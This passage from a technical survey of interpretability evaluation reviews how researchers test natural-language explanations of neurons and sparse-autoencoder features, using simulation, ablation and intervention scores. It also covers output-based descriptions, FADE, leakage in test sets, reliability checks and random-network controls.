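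The study compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The best average correlation was only about 0.2, achieved by Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's method that fits the whole range of activations. MAIA and another method based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attributed this partly to the two methods' focus on top-activating images, which leads to overly specific phrases.

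This ranking is somewhat circular, since SigLIP helped choose the winning explanations and also supplied the prior for pooling the ratings. The 2025 version also reports results with a uniform prior. Linear Explanations still led on both classifiers, but by smaller margins, not much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

Using SigLIP as the only judge cost almost nothing and gave an error about 15% higher than the human study did. The researchers still regard human evaluation as the gold standard. But they checked both methods against ImageNet's own labels, on concepts that SigLIP and untrained raters can mostly recognise. They warn that crowdworkers may favour simple explanations over ones that need specialist knowledge, so the judges would have to be experts for a neuron that responds to something like a particular kind of tissue damage in medical scans.

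## Testing the explanation against the neuron's effect on the model

An explanation can predict every activation of a neuron without showing how the neuron affects the model. When a neuron fires, the second matrix in its block turns the activation into a small change to the token's list of numbers, which later layers may or may not use. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a minimal example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, where two units always have the same activation but the output depends only on the second. Any explanation would get the same simulation score for both units on any text, yet changing the first unit's activation would not affect the output. Huang and colleagues describe a concept represented by a unit like the first as encoded but not used.

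To find out whether the model uses a neuron, researchers have to change its activation and look at the output. They can remove the activation (ablation), raise it (steering), or replace it with the value from another input. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary for some behaviour on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in that context.

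### Ablation scoring

Bills and colleagues devised a test that puts the simulator's predictions back into the network. They run the model on a text normally, then with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulated ones, and then with every activation replaced by the neuron's mean. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

1 − E_x[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E_x[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))].

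Here m(x) denotes the model's next-token probabilities at each position of text x. n = s(x) means that neuron n's activations are replaced with the simulated ones, and n = μ means that they are replaced with the neuron's average activation. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. AvgJSD averages it over the positions in a text, and E_x averages over texts.

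Suppose replacing the neuron's activations with their mean shifts the model's output by 0.010 on average, and replacing them with the simulated activations shifts it by 0.004. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, one that is only as good as the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Bills and colleagues found the correlation score a reasonable proxy for the ablation score, according to Atkinson and Feucht. A rough calculation suggests why. For small errors, the divergence grows with the square of the error in the activation. If the output were equally sensitive to the neuron on every token, the numerator would be proportional to the simulation's average squared error and the denominator to the variance of the true activations. When the simulated activations are converted to the neuron's units with the best linear fit, their ratio is 1 −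 r², where r is the correlation, so the ablation score would be r². A correlation of 0.8 would correspond to an ablation score of 0.64.

The two scores can differ when the model's sensitivity to errors in the simulated activations varies. An error has less effect where the model already gives one next word nearly all the probability than where it spreads the probability over several. The scale of the simulated activations also affects the ablation score but not the correlation. If they are exactly twice the real ones, the correlation is 1, but the ablation score for a neuron that rarely fires is about 0, because the error on each firing is as large as the real activation.

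Ablation scoring checks the predicted activations, with more weight on the tokens where mistakes would change the output. It still doesn't test whether an explanation describes the neuron's effect. OpenAI's full-stop neuron would score close to 1 with the explanation "full stops", whatever effect the neuron has on the model. The score is also a ratio, so a neuron with almost no influence can score as well as an important one.

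Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, applied the idea to a whole layer of Pythia-160M. They first replaced one feed-forward block with a transcoder, a network much like an SAE that approximates the block's output. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active on any token. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then predicted each feature's activation on the last token from the feature's explanation and the text. When these predictions replaced all the real activations, Pythia predicted text about as badly as it did with the block's output set to zero.

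The main cause was false alarms. A simulator that correctly rejects 99% of inactive features still predicts about 320 active features per token, ten times too many, and this one correctly rejected only around 80%. To keep false alarms down to 32 per token, it would need to correctly reject about 99.9%. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the predictions so that each feature fired as often as it should, which removed many false alarms but also many hits. A stronger simulator would probably do better than this small one. But an explanation that doesn't mention the condition separating "stop" from "don't stop" can't give any simulator that information.

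### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies an activation from one input to another. Huang and colleagues use it to test whether a neuron transmits the concept named in its explanation. They start with a task that depends on the concept and the model always gets right. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024 and "The year after 2000 is" with 2001.

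Suppose the explanation of neuron a is "years". The tester runs the model on the source input, which contains 2000, and records the neuron's activation, z. The tester then runs the model on the base input, which contains 2023, but sets the neuron to z and leaves everything upstream as it was. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, or something else, the neuron evidently doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task. In symbols, the explanation passes if

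τ(M_{a←z}(b)) = τ(M(s))

for every base input b and source input s. M(s) is the state of the model on s, M_{a←z}(b) is its state on b with the neuron set to z, and τ reads off the behaviour of interest, in this case the predicted year. The share of pairs for which the equation holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The researchers chose common concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL. They wrote two tasks for each concept, including converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital, and tested 256 pairs of inputs per task. They also swapped neurons in groups of 1%, 6%, 12% and so on of a layer, chosen for having the highest-scoring GPT-4 explanations, for firing most selectively on the relevant tokens, or at random.

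Neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks. Number neurons did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. The layer therefore contained neurons that mattered for these concepts, but GPT-4's explanations were a poor guide to which ones to edit.

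The test is demanding, though, and its design may account for part of the result. The pairs used only strings that fit the explanation, so a swap might replace one year with another. If a neuron fires equally strongly on every year, its activation is the same in both runs and swapping it has no effect. The model could still use that neuron to detect that a year is present, which is all that the explanation "years" implies. The formal definition also allows fillers outside the concept, such as "college", and swaps with those would test whether the model uses the neuron this way.

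The objection doesn't explain the gap between the methods, since the more successful neurons were also chosen for firing on the concept and not elsewhere. But that choice used activations on the test inputs themselves, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from other text. Selecting the neurons on separate inputs would make the comparison fairer.

### Describing what a neuron promotes

Some units are easier to describe by their output than by their input. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. They call this an output feature. The texts that activate it may seem unrelated because the model must infer from context that a word about reputation is coming. The explainer would have to make the same inference to see what the texts share.

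Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compare two cheap ways to find such descriptions. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction v by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into token scores,

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

and gives the explainer the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step before this multiplication. TokenChange instead amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and lists the tokens whose scores change most. VocabProj needs only one multiplication, but it ignores everything the later layers do. TokenChange includes their effects because it runs the model.

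The researchers tested both these descriptions and ordinary ones, written from the texts that activated the feature most strongly, in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and a description passed if the average activation was higher on the first set. For the output test, they amplified the feature in the model being studied while it continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

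For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time and VocabProj descriptions 71%, but VocabProj descriptions did better on the output test. For SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, taken from the numbers passed between layers, ordinary descriptions passed 49% of the time, VocabProj descriptions 57% and TokenChange descriptions 55%. Combining input and output evidence generally did best on both tests, which is a good reason to give an explainer both kinds. The input test is lenient, since "the word stop" would pass it for a neuron that fires on only some sentences about stopping.

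A feature's input and output descriptions can differ and still fit together. One feature fires mainly on sentences about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest that it promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone. The researchers also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, all of which had passed both tests. In 41% the two descriptions were similar, and in 23% they described different aspects that made sense together. In another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in 13% there was no clear connection. A difference between the two descriptions therefore does not by itself count against either one.

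The output-based methods VocabProj and TokenChange can only describe effects expressible as tokens, so they may miss a feature that tracks position in a sentence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also acknowledge that their output test is noisy and that they didn't separate what a feature promotes from what it suppresses.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features of Gemma 2 models separately on their inputs and outputs. The input score is the share of a feature's top activating tokens that are also among the tokens its direction promotes. The output score measures how much steering raises the probability of those promoted tokens. Few features scored high on both. High input scores were mostly in early layers and high output scores mostly in late ones.

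One early feature fired on the word "primary", and its direction seemed to promote the same word. When the researchers steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A late feature associated with "hair" had an input score of 0, but moderate steering produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Discarding features with low output scores raised the average score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another.

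### FADE: four ways to fail

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four measures, each from 0 to 1, to test a description against both what activates the neuron and how the neuron affects the model's output. A language model writes texts that fit the description and rates how clearly other texts express it, and the researchers discard those it rates as partial matches.

| Measure | Procedure | What a low score suggests |
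|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Compare activations on texts written from the description with those on random text | The description is too vague or broad to produce activating text |
| Responsiveness | Compare activations on natural texts that contain the concept with those that don't | The neuron doesn't distinguish the concept in ordinary text |
| Purity | Check whether the strongest activations are all on texts with the concept | The neuron also fires on other things |
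| Faithfulness | Change the activation and count continuations that contain the concept | Changing the neuron doesn't make the model write about the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness are both |2 · AUC − 1|, and purity is the area under the precision-recall curve. All three measure how well the neuron detects the concept, so purity falls when the neuron often fires on inputs that lack the concept.

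The feature described as "belt" shows why the measures are more useful separately than averaged. It fires on the idiom "under someone's belt". A model asked for texts about belts writes about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the judge accepts the natural texts that activate the feature as being about "belt". A more specific description would fix this. A feature with high clarity and low purity needs a different fix, because its description is right about one thing that activates the feature but leaves out others.

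Faithfulness is the largest rise in concept-related continuations that any tested change can produce, as a share of the possible rise:

max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀).

R₀ is the share of continuations with the concept when the unit is set to zero, and R_max is the largest share at any other setting. If the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the unit at zero and in 19% at the setting that produces it most often, faithfulness is 0.17. Faithfulness also averaged 0.17 for one set of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. For the model's neurons, the average was about 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the layer.

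This gap probably makes neurons look less influential than they are. Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's own activation by various factors, which changes little on text where the neuron is barely active. For SAE features, they used multiples of the highest activation found in a large dataset, which is a strong intervention on any text. They also warn that the measure handles inhibitory neurons badly. If a concept is already rare in the model's output, a neuron that makes it rarer hardly changes the count.

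FADE also shows that a high simulation score can guarantee little. Among the Llama neurons that Choi and colleagues had explained, the 10% with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Boggust and colleagues later used all four measures to compare their structured patterns with English descriptions.

### Do activation scores predict the results of interventions?

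The most direct evidence is discouraging. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and an intervention-based one. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole autoencoders and measured how much selecting features improved steering with each one. The improvement had almost no relation to the autoencoder's interpretability score (rank correlation −0.07).

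Guo and colleagues explain why activations can't settle the question. Ordinary text reveals how the output varies over the activations that ordinary text produces, but an intervention can push the model in a direction that never occurs there. Two networks could behave identically on all the observed text and react in opposite ways to the push. They therefore recommend calculating the effect from the network itself. If Δ is the change an intervention makes to the activations H, and F is the output of interest, its average effect is approximately

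α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)].

The gradient ∇F gives the output's sensitivity to each activation, and one backward pass through the model computes it for a prompt.

Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models with eleven kinds of task. When they ablated single features and the output changed, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97% of cases. A linear prediction based on how the feature's activation varied with the output was right in only 17 to 35%. This is worse than chance partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the linear prediction used only the last token, where many of the features never fire.

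In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the gap between a feature's rank and its effect on the output but doesn't measure it. The gradient was also unreliable for most features when the researchers steered them to five times their highest observed activation.

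Other 2026 studies also found that selecting features by activation is unreliable. *ScopeSAE* (2026) amplified features that were more active on helpful responses. With one common type of autoencoder, the steered response won only 26% of comparisons, so amplifying these features usually made the response worse. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), the effect of selected features rose steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of cases, compared with 46.6% for random active features. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that between 2.7% and 46% of features, depending on the model and layer, didn't respond at any steering strength tested.

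Most of this research is about choosing features that control some behaviour, and few of the studies scored a written explanation. The research gives good reason to doubt that a neuron described as "helpful language" will make a model helpful, but no reason to doubt that the neuron fires on helpful language. Guo and colleagues still consider activation-based scores useful for finding candidates to test.

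### When one neuron does too little

A null result for one neuron is weak evidence against its explanation, because networks spread concepts over many neurons, and if one disappears, others may carry the same information. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind chatbot personas, avoids ablation for this reason and steers in both directions instead. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

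The choice of output to measure also affects how small an effect one can detect. Huang and colleagues looked at the most likely next token, so a neuron that raised the probability of "2001" from 1% to 5% would count as having no effect. Log-probabilities reveal much smaller changes, and a gradient reveals the effect of even a tiny change in the neuron's activation.

For SAE features, the autoencoder's own errors can also hide a small effect. Encoding and decoding a layer changes it even when no feature is edited, because the autoencoder never rebuilds the layer perfectly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each intervention with a run that encodes and decodes without an edit. Guo and colleagues instead add the reconstruction error back. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that this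 isolates the edit but may still leave the model in a state it would never reach on its own.

The usual reply to this objection is to test neurons in groups. If 60 neurons all have explanations about years, a tester can swap them all at once, and their combined effect may be measurable even when no individual effect is. The control has to be a random group of the same size from the same layer, because swapping more neurons raises the success rate no matter how the tester chooses them. When the group is the whole layer, every method selects the same neurons and gets the same result.

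Huang and colleagues got large effects from groups of neurons chosen by activation, which supports part of the objection. But groups chosen by GPT-4's explanations mostly did no better than random, so group tests don't vindicate those explanations. Even a successful group test wouldn't confirm every explanation in the group, since ten of the 60 year neurons could have wrong explanations and contribute nothing. To judge one neuron, a tester could compare the group's effect with and without it, although redundancy may hide its contribution there too.

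### When activation tests are enough

The right test depends on how the explanation will be used. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* sets out different evidence for different claims. A claim about what a feature responds to needs correct predictions on unseen examples, including ones that activate the feature, ones that don't, and ideally near misses. A claim about the feature's role in the model needs a targeted intervention that has the predicted effect. A claim that the feature is a good way to control the model also needs comparisons with other methods and checks for side effects. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, similarly argue that the test has to follow from what an explanation claims, though they write about explanations that rank input features by importance.

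Activation tests are enough when people use only the activation itself. For example, an auditor of the AI-text detector that Dugan and colleagues built needs to know what makes each feature fire, not whether the language model uses the feature when it writes. The same applies to searching a corpus for texts on a subject, or to an alarm that sounds when a feature fires. *Beyond Top Activations* limits its comparison to explanations of what triggers activation.

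Anyone who attributes the model's behaviour to a neuron, or plans to change that behaviour by editing the neuron, needs to test it with interventions. Suppose an engineer wants a model to stop mentioning days of the week and finds a neuron whose explanation is "days of the week". Perfect precision and recall would show that the neuron detects days, but removing it might leave the model's output unchanged. The engineer has to ablate the neuron and count how often the model still mentions days, using the kinds of prompts the edited model will receive. Success on a few prompts isn't enough. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that the effect of steering can vary widely between inputs and that steering sometimes fails altogether.

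## Checking that the score measures the explanation

A good result on any of these tests is evidence for an explanation only if a bad explanation would have done worse. Testers often assume this without checking. When researchers checked in 2025 and 2026, they found that a simple rule can solve some test sets without any explanation, and that features of some networks with random weights score about as well as features of trained networks.

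### Scores that need no explanation

Neuronpedia stores many fuzzing runs, in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit an explanation. Chen looked for ways to answer correctly without using the explanation or the words of the text. For 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, a rule that only counts the marked tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

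The rule works because of how the website's code places the marks. In a text that activates the feature, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest one. In a silent text it marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. Weakly active tokens raise that average but don't get marked, so silent texts get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 for activating texts. Within a run, every silent text has the same number of marks, so the rule is to answer no when a text has exactly that number and yes otherwise.

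Chen gave the rule that number, which a language model in the same position wouldn't have. A second rule doesn't need the number. It answers yes whenever a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run. Chen fixed this rule and the test in advance, and on 500 further features the rule reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs with a Gemma model, the second rule's lead was too uncertain to show that it did better than the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so all these figures depend on marks that Chen rebuilt by running a version of the website's code. That version reproduced the stored order of the items in every run.

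EleutherAI's current code has a different leak. In 32-token texts, it always marks the 25th token if the text is non-activating, but marks that token in only 4.3% of activating texts. Checking whether that token is marked therefore gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978 without using the explanation. Detection avoids the problem because its texts have no marks.

How well can any rule do from the marks alone? Let TV be the largest gap between the share of activating texts and the share of silent texts that fall in some group defined by their marks. The best possible balanced accuracy is then

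½(1 + TV).

Suppose every silent text has four marks, while 95% of the activating texts have fewer and the other 5% also have four. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' mark counts is then 0.95, and a rule that uses only the number of marks can score 0.975. If the mark counts in both groups come from the same distribution, TV is 0 and no such rule can be expected to score above 0.5.

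Chen rebuilt the items in this way, and the count rule fell to 0.499. A Llama judge with 70 billion parameters had scored 0.861 on the original items, and its score changed by only 0.001, so it evidently hadn't been exploiting the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have been, since it accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark, although its answers didn't track the number of marks. The count rule's results therefore don't prove that the judges exploited the marks, but they do mean that a score of 0.84 on the original items isn't enough to show that an explanation is good.

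Simulation tests can also reward predictions that don't depend on the explanation. Neuronpedia cuts its 17-token snippets around the feature's peak, and in 91.3% of the activating snippets the peak falls on the ninth token, which is the middle one. For 49 features, a rule that predicts activation only on the middle token had an average correlation of 0.720, while Jev, using the explanations, averaged 0.478. Chen also trained a small model to predict which tokens fire in such snippets, and without any explanations it reached 83% of its score with them. On new 64-token passages, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere, the middle-token rule's correlation dropped to 0.003.

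### How much of a correlation lies within texts

OpenAI's 2023 test sets mix top-activating excerpts with random ones, so a predictor can get part of the correlation just by distinguishing the two groups. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen calculated the score of a predictor that gives every token in a text the same value, the text's true average activation. This predictor contains no information about individual tokens, yet it averaged 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator using the explanations.

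A formula separates the two sources of credit:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

r_w is the correlation between the true and predicted activations after subtracting each one's average within each text, so it measures how well the predictor finds the right tokens within a text. r_b is the correlation between the true and predicted text averages, weighted by text length. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. If a predictor gives all the tokens in each text the same value, η̂ is 1, the r_w term disappears, and the score can't exceed η.

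Suppose a neuron is tested on five top excerpts and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. It outputs 1 on eight tokens in each top excerpt and 0 on all other tokens. The total variation is 37.5, of which 2.5 is between texts, so η² is 0.067 and η is 0.26. If the explanation is "sports reports", and the simulator predicts 5 for every token in the top excerpts and 0 for every token in the others, the score is 0.26, even though the simulator hasn't distinguished the 40 tokens on which the neuron fires from the other tokens in the same excerpts.

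As Chen points out, this credit may be deserved, because an explanation can correctly describe the kind of text in which a neuron fires. The 0.288 is also a hard standard to meet, since it depends on true averages that no simulator has. But a much cruder rule scored 0.227 by predicting 1 for each neuron's five top excerpts, which OpenAI's files list first, and 0 for the rest. GPT-4 had no access to that order, so this result is about the test set, not how GPT-4 got its score.

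Reporting the two terms separately solves most of the problem. On the new 64-token passages, Jev averaged 0.331, of which 0.285 came from within texts and 0.045 from differences between them. Most of its success came from finding the right tokens within a text, which a pooled correlation alone wouldn't have shown.

### Shuffled explanations

The easiest control is to give the scorer an explanation of a different feature, changing nothing else. On the new passages, this lowered Jev's average from 0.331 to 0.013, and the real explanation scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. The average for an untuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 0.194 to 0.019. The small model that Chen trained on the leaky snippets kept 31% of its score on those snippets when the explanations were shuffled, which suggests that training can teach a simulator the layout of the test.

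A score can pass this control and still fail to beat a rule that needs no explanation. On the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, shuffling the explanations lowered Jev's average from 0.197 to 0.017, so Jev was clearly using them, but 0.197 is still below the 0.288 scored by the true text averages. Chen therefore counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items with the real explanation and does not beat it with a shuffled one. On the new passages, Jev easily beat every fixed-position rule, but its lead over the text averages, which scored 0.166 there, was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

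A randomly shuffled explanation is still easy to beat. The "stop" neuron might receive the explanation "names of rivers", and "the word stop" would easily outscore that despite its 850 false alarms. A tester can make the control harder by borrowing the explanation of a feature that fires on similar text. A broadened or narrowed version of the explanation itself is harder still, and it applies the idea behind the extra-labels and missing-labels tests to the whole scoring procedure. If "the word stop" scores as well as "stop after don't or won't", the procedure can't detect the missing condition, even if both score far above "names of rivers".

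### Are published rankings wrong?

Chen tested whether the leak in the snippets changes the order of features by comparing Jev's scores for the same 49 features on the snippets and on the new passages. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. The snippet scores also correlated with the success of the middle-token rule, but less strongly, at 0.51. By the criterion fixed in advance, the leak affects the scores, but the test didn't show that it reorders features.

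The test wasn't very sensitive, though. When Chen planted a leak in half of the features, the same criterion detected no harm in any of the 200 trials. A published comparison of two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, one with 16,000 features and one with 131,000, is more reassuring. Their fuzzing scores differed by 0.03, and removing the clues in the marks changed that gap by only 0.004. At present there is good reason to distrust the level of a score on these items, but little evidence either way about whether most rankings are reliable.

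### Repeating the measurement

Repeating a test won't reveal a leak that affects every run. The count rule, for example, would score about 0.97 each time. Repetition shows whether a feature keeps its score when a tester changes something that shouldn't matter.

Van der Ben and colleagues tested four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (FADE's measure of whether the strongest activations are all on texts with the concept). They changed one thing at a time, using four text collections, five random samples of ten texts from the 100 that activated each feature most strongly, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini) and three rewordings of each explanation.

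Their measure of stability is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance of the lasting differences between features and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's scores across repetitions. If features differ by a standard deviation of 0.1 and a new draw moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.2, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. The same movement matters less when features differ more. With a standard deviation of 0.3 between features, the ICC would be 0.69. An estimate can come out slightly below zero when one feature's scores vary among themselves as much as the scores of different features do.

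The table gives the ICC for features of Pythia-160M, followed by the one for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

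By the usual convention, 0.75 is good and anything below 0.5 is poor. Detection and simulation held up equally well under rewording. But under a new draw every score was poor, and a feature's simulation score on one draw had no detectable relation to its score on the next.

Average scores don't show this, because they barely change even when the ranking of individual features does. Two random selections of ten features out of 250 would share 0.4 of a feature on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features from two real draws overlapped about that little or less. A researcher who picks the ten best-explained features for further study might therefore have picked an almost entirely different ten from another draw. Comparing the wording of the explanations doesn't show the problem either, since explanations from different draws remained similar by standard measures while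 their scores varied widely.

Two details of the design make these results less serious than they look. Each draw of examples was used both to write a new explanation and to test it, so the instability reflects chance in both steps. The paper also describes a prediction for every token, but its printed simulation prompt calls for one number per text. A correlation over a handful of texts would be much noisier than the standard score. However, Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them, so the results may overstate the score's stability under rewording.

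The low values for different text collections may be partly due to features that specialise in one kind of text. The number of Pythia features with at least one activating example ranged from 258 in the Pile, a large mixed collection, to 215 in Wikipedia. But the ten best features by simulation score overlapped less than chance would predict even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

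Averaging over several draws helps if the ICC is above zero. By a standard formula, the average of k independent draws has a reliability of

k · ICC / [1 + (k − 1) · ICC].

For fuzzing on Pythia, a single draw had an ICC of 0.35, so averaging six draws would bring the reliability to 0.75. Detection would need 14 draws to reach the same level. Averaging more draws wouldn't help simulation in this experiment, because its ICC of zero means there were no consistent differences between features. To test how good one particular explanation is, a tester should keep it fixed and redraw only the test texts, which this study didn't do.

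### Random networks and random features

Another control replaces the trained network with one that has random weights, and so has learned nothing about language. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to explain 100 features from each SAE and to judge the explanations by fuzzing.

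In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in the smallest models, which fits earlier work that found a clear difference in a one-layer network. In a further control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. The scores fell to nearly chance, which shows that the judge was not simply approving everything.

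That last result also suggests why a random network can do well. It still gives each token its own fixed vector, and an SAE can find the directions that belong to particular tokens. One feature from an untrained Pythia model fires on "papers" and another on "trainers". Heap and colleagues measured how specialised features are by the entropy

−Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t in its top examples. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more of them. In random networks it tended to stay low. In trained networks it rose in later layers, and only there did the researchers find features that fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations.

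If the explanation of the "papers" feature is "the word papers", it is accurate, and a test of activations should give it a high score. But that score can't show that training produced the feature, or that the feature does anything interesting. Heap and colleagues stress that their results don't rule out SAEs finding more in trained networks than in random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network, Gemma 2 2B, and restricted the SAE's training. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features and used the explanations to predict, for each feature, which of 100 texts activated it. Its accuracy averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. The researchers conclude that such scores can't be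 used to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

This restriction still left each feature plenty of room to move towards something meaningful. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along any direction at right angles to the starting one. For comparison, two unrelated directions in this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training also adjusted the encoder freely, and the encoder determines when a feature fires, which is all that the explanation describes.

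A stricter version fixed the encoder at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7. This is closer to the near-chance scores that Paulo and colleagues found for an SAE with entirely random weights. Most random firing patterns have no good short explanation, but among tens of thousands of features, some will have one by luck.

The random controls matter most to anyone who wants to claim that a method reveals what a network learned. For a search tool or an alarm that uses only the activation, an accurate explanation is just as useful even if the feature would also have existed in an untrained network. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

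### Units with a known description

All these controls compare one score with another, because the correct explanation of a real neuron isn't known. It is known for the artificial neurons in the puzzles that Bills and colleagues made in 2023, which a colleague also attempted to provide a human baseline. In one puzzle, the neuron fires when an unusual word replaces a key word in a common idiom, as "cats" does in "let sleeping cats lie". The activating words have nothing else in common, so an explainer that looks only at them will fail, and "idioms" would be far too broad an explanation. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* later used the puzzles to compare ways of prompting GPT-4. The researchers generated three explanations per puzzle with each prompt and counted how many matched the correct one.

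Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, built a much larger collection, with more than 2,000 functions. Most of them transform numbers or strings, but 200 resemble neurons. For these, the researchers instructed a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if a word is associated with a concept such as "plants and botany" and 0 if it isn't. The output of the function is

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

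where p₁ and p₀ are the model's probabilities for the two answers. "Garden" and "tree" should give high values and "car" a low one. Sixty of these functions respond to either of two concepts, like a polysemantic neuron. The answer key is slightly noisy, since words that people had linked to a concept averaged 0.85 and unrelated words averaged 0.08.

Other functions in the collection have exceptions built in. One returns a country's capital, but returns "undefined" for countries in Asia. The explainer was a language model that chose its own inputs, observed the outputs and revised its description. This worked better than describing a fixed set of examples, but even the best version failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details, which is where exceptions occur. The 48% figure describes models from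 2023, and today's are much stronger.

One of the collection's tests is lenient. A judge reads a description of a function and picks which of three input-output pairs fits it, when one pair comes from that function and the other two from different functions. The description "gives the capital of a country" passes if the pair is Germany and Berlin, even though the function does something else for every country in Asia. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore also check whether the explainer identifies the part of the domain where the function behaves differently.

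The same artificial functions can test a scoring procedure. A tester scores the full description of a function, then scores the description without its exception, and checks whether the second score is lower. Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures in a similar way, using their neurons of known function. Artificial functions are usually cleaner than real neurons, which have weak and erratic activations. A procedure that fails this test is therefore unlikely to do better on a real network, but one that passes may still fail there.

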